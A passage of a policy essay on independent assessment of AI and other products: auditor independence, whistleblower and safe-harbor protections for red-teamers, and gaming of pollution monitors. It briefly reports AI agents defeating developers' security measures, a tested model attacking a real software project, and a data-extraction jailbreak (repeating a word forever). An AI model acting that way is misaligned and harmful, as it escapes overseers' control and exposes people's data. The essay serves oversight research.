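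The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't choose the experts and faces a fine if it refuses access. These powers are new, so their value will depend on how willing the Commission is to use them and whether it can hire people who know what to ask for.

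### California's two laws on AI auditors

California has begun to regulate the assessors. Newsom signed two related laws in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of one, which addresses several of the six decisions. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with proven skill in assessing risk. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing any that misrepresent their work, have a conflict of interest or suffer a lapse in cybersecurity.

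The firm under assessment may choose the organization and pay it at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition would have done little in Gujarat, because auditors who wanted to be hired again knew which report a plant preferred, even without a contract that rewarded it. Paying the market rate can even be part of the problem, since the rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest audit.

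SB 813 also doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor. Designated organizations must report to the state each year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to include what they found at any company. If they leave something out for security or to protect trade secrets, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It would be good to apply the same redaction and retention rule to the assessments themselves.

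A firm may still volunteer for an audit because the law makes the audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have presumed in injury cases that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That protection would have made a certificate worth a lot of money, so companies would have shopped for the organization most likely to grant one. The legislature was wise to drop the provision, even though doing so removed the strongest reason to ask for an audit.

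The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may audit compliance with California's AI laws without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment, and they may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

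Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill at an earlier stage, describes the Illinois law. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on any important departures from the law's requirements, on the company's internal controls and on its own conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary.

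The developer still selects the auditor. It also largely determines the scope of the audit, because a developer whose own framework promises few tests can pass easily by running those few.

The table compares the power over selection, payment, editing and dismissal under some of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can edit or delay the findings | Who can end the work |
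|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The plant in practice, by hiring a lenient auditor | The plant |
| Experimental audit in Gujarat | A lottery | A central pool | Nobody at the plant | The organizers and the regulator |
| C8 Science Panel | DuPont and the residents jointly | DuPont | Neither side | Neither side alone |
| Health Effects Institute | Its research committee | The EPA and vehicle makers | Neither sponsor | Either sponsor, by withdrawing its money |
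| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic, through narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer writes the public summary; the state can read the full report | The developer, by hiring someone else next year |

### The November 2026 recommendations

California may soon go further than Illinois. In September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long argued for licensed private regulators,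 and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set minimum safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent assessors would have to test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

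These proposals would address two of the largest weaknesses in current law. They would make assessment compulsory and stop developers from narrowing it by promising little in their own frameworks. Starting assessment during training also matters, because an unreleased model can do harm, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But if the legislature combines a duty to hire an assessor with SB 813's rules on payment, it will recreate Gujarat's old market on a much larger scale, with every developer needing a report and many firms competing to supply one. The bill should have the state assign assessors, or at least forbid a developer to replace one without the state's consent.

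In June 2026 Anthropic, itself a developer, published a framework that would require large developers to give evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to their best models. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer and would be free to publish criticism. The framework also suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund, so that they would not depend on any single developer. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill. Under the draft, a federal center would license verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Licensing would help exclude incompetent assessors, but developers would still hire their own.

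### Too few experts

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405. They complained that auditors had no common procedures, no professional discipline and too few resources for such complex work. These groups have an interest in delay, but the complaint is mostly true. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits but postponed them to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The legislature later removed the requirement.

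A shortage of assessors makes random assignment harder. If only four teams in the world can assess a frontier model and two have ties to its developer, that leaves two to choose from. But postponing the requirement wouldn't produce more teams, because few people will start an assessment firm without customers. It would be better for the state to start with a few narrow questions that existing teams can answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether a second team gets the same results. It could add broader judgments about risk as the number of teams grows.

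Longer assignments would also make better use of scarce assessors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be preferable where an assessor needs a long time to learn how a client works. A three-year term that neither side could end without showing cause would let a team learn a developer's systems without having to please the developer every year to keep the work.

### Security and cost

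Each additional person with access to a developer's models gives thieves someone else to bribe or another laptop to steal. An assessor that works with several developers could also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. These risks are good reasons to make assessors work on the developer's own machines, vet them as strictly as employees and punish leaks. They don't justify keeping assessors out altogether, since a company with thousands of employees already trusts far more people than a six-person assessment team would add.

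Assessors can also do harm themselves. In July 2026 a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project, because the model's internet connection had been left on during the test. The institute reported no lasting damage and published an investigation, but the episode shows that assessors need the same containment rules as developers. They should also have the same duty to report containment failures.

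Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Suppose a resident team of six costs $3 million a year, at $500,000 per person, and catches 30% of the harmful products that outsiders would have missed. In the worked example, that raises the outside detection chance from 0.2 to 0.44 and prevents an average of $24 million of damage (0.1 × 0.24 × $1,000 million). This excludes any harm that the company now looks for because it expects someone else to find it. A small company with limited sales could not afford such a team, which is a reason to set a size threshold and use shared funding below it.

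### Assessors who need to be invited back

The hardest objection to answer is that assessors come to depend on the developers they assess, even if the developers don't pay them. Access to an unreleased frontier model gives an assessor influence and interesting work and helps it recruit, but the developer can withdraw that access. An assessor may therefore soften its wording or leave out a doubtful finding without being asked.

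METR's record in 2026 is evidence against the crudest version of this fear. In May it publicly judged Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in October the company gave it more access. But this is only one assessor and one company, and Anthropic gains credibility with customers and lawmakers from hosting a critic. Outsiders can't know what METR would have written if the law had guaranteed its access. A developer that cares less about its reputation for safety may invite someone else.

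The field is also very small. The contributor notes in Ziosi show that, of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie group's study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. Another works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. None of this suggests that anyone was corrupt, and governments need advisers who understand the industry. But when the same few hundred people write the rules, check the companies and work for them, a waiting period between checking a company and joining it is a modest precaution, which California included in its draft and then removed.

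A legal right of access would do more than any ethics code, because an assessor that companies can't shut out has less reason to soften its criticism. The right should cover conversations with employees as well as documents and models, since outsiders often learn from employees what to ask for. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, though the company denies that the dismissals were about speaking out.

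## Protecting the researchers who find harm

Much of the evidence against harmful products has come from people who were not appointed to assess them. Some were employees who came across a danger in their work, and others were outsiders who tested a product without asking the company. A company can often stop employees by cancelling their studies or dismissing them, and outsiders by closing their accounts or threatening to sue.

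### Project Mercury

In 2020 scientists at Meta, Facebook's owner, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how people felt after giving up Facebook. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta quoted internal documents about the study in a November 2025 court filing. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work, and that it told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

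If the allegation is true, this was suppression, which means stopping or altering an investigation, or withholding its results, after it has begun to show harm. Suppression is easier to prove than strategic ignorance because it leaves documents and witnesses. One Meta employee allegedly worried that keeping quiet would make the company resemble the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

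Meta's spokesman replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Studies of this kind do have a weakness, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason. But a flaw in a pilot is normally a reason to design a better study.

Better studies found similar effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. Academics ran a much larger experiment with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election, but did not publish this result until 2025. They found that six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. Meta deserves some credit for cooperating. Mercury's result was probably in the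 right direction, but the average effect is small. Both academic experiments studied adults, so they don't answer the question about teenage girls.

### Research on children in virtual reality

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) records the testimony of two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, at a Senate hearing on 9 September 2025. Sattizahn was one of six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn statements. According to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*, he testified that researchers in Germany learned that children using Meta's virtual-reality headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos. He said Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence.

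In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn described how Meta's lawyers controlled sensitive research. They rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the answer, and made researchers change others so they would collect less incriminating data. They also ruled out certain analyses, edited reports and restricted who inside the company could read them.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It denied ever banning all research with young people, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. It also argued that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers had interviewed a mother, with her consent, and had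 not collected the child's identity. He added that the six whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies, under the lawyers' restrictions.

The whistleblowers object to limits on what researchers could ask. They never claimed that Meta allowed no research, so the figure of 180 does not refute them. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) cited a sworn statement that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. A company could approve hundreds of studies under such a rule and still learn little about eating disorders.

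The senators also reported that Meta's lawyers had turned down research partly to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on the platform. Under American children's privacy law, a service for the general public needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data only if it actually knows that the user is under 13. If the whistleblowers are right, this evidence-triggered rule led Meta to avoid gathering evidence that children were using its platform.

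### What the courts have decided

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them. The privilege does not apply if the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington applied that exception to four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from lawyers. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lawyers advised them to "remove", "block" and "limit" research. In two of the documents, the lawyers advised cutting passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed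 advice to obscure its liability, but she expressly did not decide whether it had done so. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn the order, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

Two California courts kept the same four documents privileged. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the federal court's reasoning. Some of the edits the lawyers discussed never happened, and Meta still had the earlier versions of the files that did change. Since nobody had destroyed evidence, the court protected the advice but ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions. Meta says these were routine discussions and that it deleted no findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

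So one court has found reason to suspect misconduct, but none has found that Meta destroyed research. Meta has fared worse in court over harm to users. TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, and that a day later a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

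Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 sales. Meta must also hire an independent auditor who may speak directly to the states' attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

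None of these outcomes establishes what happened to Project Mercury. The first school district with a trial date settled with Meta in May, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026). The next school district trial is due in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget*.

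### Why companies avoid written findings

The New Mexico jurors saw internal Meta reports on child safety and heard from whistleblowers who had left the company, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. A rival that had never studied child safety would have had fewer such reports for a jury to read. Lawyers at other companies will notice this, and many already advise employees to be careful about what they write down.

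The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, defended such advice in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta. They argued that lawyers routinely correct careless language, for example when an employee presents a guess as the company's conclusion or calls something negligent without knowing the term's legal meaning. They also warned that companies will ask lawyers fewer questions about how to obey the law if they can't be sure those questions will stay private.

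Those are good reasons to protect a lawyer's comments on a draft, but they are weaker when a lawyer advises a company not to run a study, because then no draft exists. The brief quotes one of the California rulings, which protects advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Plaintiffs may point out that a company stopped a study, but they can't see what its lawyers said about it.

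A legislature can work around this without weakening privilege. It could require large developers to log each safety study when it begins, keep every version of the plan and results, and record who changed or ended the study and when. An authority would then learn that a company had removed a question about teenagers' diets from a survey, and could ask the company to put it back. The statute should also state that test results are never privileged, even if a lawyer ordered the test.

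A 2005 federal law gives hospitals broader protection. They can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, although they can still get their medical records. An AI law could similarly keep engineers' frank discussion of a failure out of private lawsuits while giving the authority full access. Some injured people would then lose evidence they need, so the protection should cover opinions about what went wrong and leave the underlying data open to discovery.

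### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company wrote that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

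The researchers gave a different account in online posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

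Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not described the information or the breach. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives model weights or customers' data to an outsider, even a respected evaluator. But if "sensitive information" includes whatever an evaluator most needs to know, the company's confidentiality policy determines what the evaluator finds.

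The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if the company's account is accurate, since colleagues who don't know what they're allowed to say will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by agreeing with each assessor on a written list of secrets that employees may not discuss, and promising not to punish anyone for answering questions about anything else.

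### Who California protects

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, the same as for incident reports.

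Suppose an engineer who tests models for loss of control learns that her employer released one without running a test promised in its safety framework. She writes to the attorney general, naming the model, the test and the release date, and attaches the message in which a manager canceled the test. The law protects this report. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

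The law also bars contracts that prevent such reports, since companies can use money as well as threats to silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI warned departing employees in its exit documents that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Large developers in California must now offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on any investigation that follows.

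*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to the bill that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Earlier versions covered contractors and unpaid advisers, who do much of the testing of AI models. "Illusion" is too strong, since the rules on proof are useful to the people they cover. California's general labor law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior. But an AI company can legally do many dangerous things, and employees outside the safety teams have no special protection for reporting them.

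The OpenAI dispute exposes another gap in SB 53. The law does not protect employees who report a danger to METR, whatever the danger is, because METR is neither a public authority nor anyone's superior. The simplest amendment would protect reports to any assessor working under the law or under an agreement with the developer.

New York's general whistleblower law shows that a wider rule is workable. It covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It has no threshold of 50 victims, and it protects people who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law.

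### Europe's reporting channel and the bill in Congress

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. A company that punishes someone who has made a report must prove it had another reason. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report anonymously in any official EU language and staff can ask them questions without learning who they are.

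The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous practice may not be covered. It protects people who go to the press mainly when an authority has failed to act or in an emergency. A larger obstacle is that the leading developers have most of their staff in California. An engineer there can report to the AI Office, but if her employer dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on American courts and law.

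No federal law fills the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry. It would protect those who report security flaws, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who won a retaliation claim could get their job back and double their lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive the bill's protections. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

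The following table applies the California and European rules to some likely cases. It leaves out general labor law, which may help some of the people in these cases.

| Who reports what | SB 53 | EU directive, for staff working in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A loss-of-control tester tells a public authority that the company skipped a promised test | Protected | Protected if the omission may breach the AI Act |
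| The same tester tells an outside evaluator | Not protected | Usually not protected |
| A contractor who tests models tells a public authority about a breach of AI law | Not protected | Protected |
| A product designer tells a public authority that a chatbot harms lonely teenagers | Not protected | Protected only if the harm may involve a breach of EU law |
| A safety employee tells a journalist about a catastrophic risk | Not protected | Protected only in an emergency or when official channels have failed |

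### When protection makes companies look less

Protecting employees raises the chance that a bad result gets out, so a bad result costs the company more on average. In the version of the worked example where the company may hide a bad result, testing cost it 7.5 and not testing cost 10, so it tested. If protecting employees raises the chance of exposure after a test from 0.2 to 0.4, testing costs 2 − 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = 17.5, and the company stops testing. It would stop testing at any chance of exposure above 0.25.

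A leak may have led Meta to control its internal research more tightly. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and the press internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Sattizahn says that afterwards lawyers reviewed nearly every research report he published and edited its results. This is one witness's account, and Meta denies that lawyers edit results. But a company that expects leaks has an obvious reason to produce fewer findings that employees might want to leak.

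Legislatures should still protect whistleblowers, because hidden results do the public little good. But they should also require companies to look for harm, so that a company can't legally avoid leaks by canceling a study. An employee who reveals a canceled study would then have a violation to report.

### Testing a product without permission

University engineers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions by driving ordinary cars with measuring equipment on board. Researchers usually can't test a chatbot that independently, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can refuse them service.

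The tests also look like misuse. To learn whether a chatbot will help make a weapon or write threatening messages, a researcher has to ask it to. Most developers' terms of service forbid such requests, and automated systems may close the account of anyone who makes many of them. Around the end of 2023, the illustrator Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

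Researchers also worry about lawsuits and prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a system don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. These changes help a tester with an ordinary account, but a company could still argue that someone it has banned has no authorization. It is unclear whether a test for racial bias or emotional dependency counts as security research.

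Neither change stops a company from suing for breach of contract. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published. A well-funded organization can survive such a suit, but a graduate student who receives a lawyer's letter will probably drop the project.

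### Safe harbors and shared reports of flaws

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI developers to offer two protections for good-faith testing. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbor would protect the researchers' accounts from bans. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

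Companies already made similar promises to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but usually not to those who studied what a model would say or do. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that developers let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, so that a company could not just pick friendly ones. They also wanted a fair appeal for anyone who lost an account. The scheme would be of little use to criminals, because it would protect only people who identified themselves and reported what they found.

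A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. A researcher would name the system and version, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would run programs to receive these reports, with safe harbors for the researchers who file them. A coordination center would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

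Software companies have worked this way for decades, and AI researchers have sometimes done the same without a formal system. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. They had no center to contact, so they had to work out for themselves which other developers to warn.

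Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to people who could defeat the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Such programs pay for answers to questions the company has chosen, and OpenAI required participants to keep their findings secret, so they do little to raise the chance that outsiders will detect harm. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programs for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can make to good-faith AI testers.

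The European code of practice goes furthest in protecting researchers. Its signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service or misusing personal data, and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and his co-authors wanted, but each company chooses the evaluators under its own published criteria, and Meta has refused to sign. A statute could extend the same promise to anyone who follows the rules.

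### Data for researchers under European law

Even a tester with a secure account sees only how a product answers that tester. To find out how it affects millions of people, researchers need the company's data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of that data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated those services as "very large".

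Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish. They apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The study must concern a risk to society that the Act recognizes, such as harm to children or to mental health. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

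Under this procedure, a regulator rather than the company's lawyers would decide whether the study goes ahead, which was the main question in the Meta dispute. The procedure can't recover a study that the company canceled or data it never collected. Platforms have also resisted an older and simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to such data too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

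The Act was written for social media and search, and a chatbot fits neither category neatly. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. Even if the Commission designates that feature, researchers may not get data about ordinary conversations, where emotional dependency would appear. A legislature that wants such data should name chatbots in the law and require researchers to use aggregate data or work in secure rooms.

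### Louisiana's limits on air monitoring

Governments can also discourage outsiders from gathering evidence. Many people in Louisiana live beside chemical plants, and some community groups measure the air with sensors that cost a few hundred dollars. In 2024 the state passed the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act, which requires groups to follow EPA-approved methods if they use their readings to allege a violation of air pollution law. Those methods can require equipment costing tens of thousands of dollars. The penalty for violating the act can reach $32,500 a day, plus $1 million if the violation is intentional.

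Supporters of the law reasonably worry that cheap sensors can be wrong and that a false alarm can frighten a town. But a regulator can give a poor reading little weight or send an inspector with a better instrument. The threat of a fine keeps the reading from reaching the regulator at all. Several groups sued in May 2025, arguing that the law violates their freedom of speech.

An AI law could have the same effect by accident. California's rule that AI auditors must register from 2029 makes sense for firms that sell audits, but officials should make clear that it does not apply to university researchers or journalists who test chatbots and publish the results.

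### Making companies pay for missing studies

Employees and outsiders often only suspect that a product causes harm, and suspicion isn't enough to win damages in court if nobody has studied whether the product can cause that harm.

In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), law professor Alexandra Lahav proposed that if a company had a duty to investigate its product and failed to do so, a court could order it to pay for the research. The people suing would have to show that the company breached the duty and that there were good grounds for suspicion, but not that the product caused their illness. Wendy Wagner, who described the ignorance equilibrium, made a related argument in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023) that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should directly address a company's deliberate ignorance.

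The remedy could change what companies do before anyone sues. Suppose that in the worked example a court-ordered study would cost the company 2 and expose any harm, at the usual cost of 500. An order would cost the company 2 + 0.1 × 500 = 52 on average. Without an order, not looking still costs 10, while looking voluntarily costs 22. The company would do better to look if it thought the chance of a court ordering the study was above about 0.29.

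Suing to force a company to fund a study may be hard. Plaintiffs need money and a lawyer, the study may find nothing, and winning brings no damages unless the law provides for them. Judges are also poorly qualified to design medical research, and if slight suspicion were enough to sue, competitors or activists could force companies to pay for pointless studies. A court could leave the design to independent scientists, as the settlement over DuPont's chemical PFOA did, and require plaintiffs to produce some evidence, such as a pattern of complaints or an employee's account of a canceled study.

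Delay is a greater problem for AI than for chemicals, because a developer could replace its model and delete most of its usage records long before a study as slow as the one on PFOA was finished. As soon as a court accepted the case, it would have to order the developer to preserve old models and a sample of records, or the scientists would have little left to study.

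## Finding gaps and gaming in what firms measure

Records that a court or regulator manages to save may contain no sign of harm. This may be because the product is safe, because nobody measured the harm, or because someone measured it only when it was unlikely to appear. Economists who study air pollution have found good ways to tell these cases apart, because a satellite can observe the air above a monitor even when the monitor is off.

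### Cleaner air on monitored days

American counties must keep particle pollution, such as soot and dust, below federal limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits, and the area can lose federal highway money. Monitoring the air every day costs roughly twice as much as monitoring it every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It published all the monitoring dates for each year before the year began.

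In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used NASA satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. The readings showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Weather is an unlikely explanation because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared where a site closed for good. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. People evidently reduced pollution on monitored days when a bad reading would have harmed them most.

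Local governments probably contributed, since the limit applies to the county and not to any one factory. They can issue public warnings that urge people to drive less, and these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so it explains little of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products plants, which often have spare capacity and could shift production by a day. This is only a correlation, and the study doesn't show that any particular plant shifted production.

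The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometers wide. It is therefore better for comparing days than for measuring what people breathe.

More frequent checks look more promising than a random schedule. Staff have to collect and analyze the filters by hand, so the local agency would know even randomly chosen dates, and it may itself have a reason to cheat. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs that some of those sites were still open to gaming.

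### Monitors that stop when pollution is coming

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge from Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. This was the monitor's longest gap in a decade, and the EPA attributed it to an equipment malfunction.

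Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether the monitor tended to stop when high readings were likely, using 21 occasions between 2007 and 2014 when the authorities had warned of high pollution. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but the rate was about 29 percentage points lower on the day of a warning and the day before. Over the whole week around a warning, it was 10 points lower. When they moved the warnings to random dates 5,000 times, a change that large appeared only 1.4% of the time.

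They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. The typical monitor did not look suspicious. Chance alone would make about 68 monitors look suspicious at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for this and checked whether the suspicious monitors were close together. They found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties violating a federal standard were 64% more likely to look suspicious than monitors in other counties of the same state.

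Federal rules made this kind of gaming easy. A monitor could typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignored the missing days. Suppose a monitor is scheduled to run for 100 days, 20 of which will be badly polluted. An agency that can forecast those 20 days can skip them all, report clean air on the other 80, and stay within the 25% limit.

Mu and colleagues suggest filling each gap with an estimate based on nearby monitors or satellite data, so that skipping measurements on a polluted day no longer improves the record. Nearby monitors could fill only about 39% of the gaps, but a model using satellite data could fill them all. By these estimates, pollution at the suspicious monitors exceeded the level of the annual limit on 23% of the missing days.

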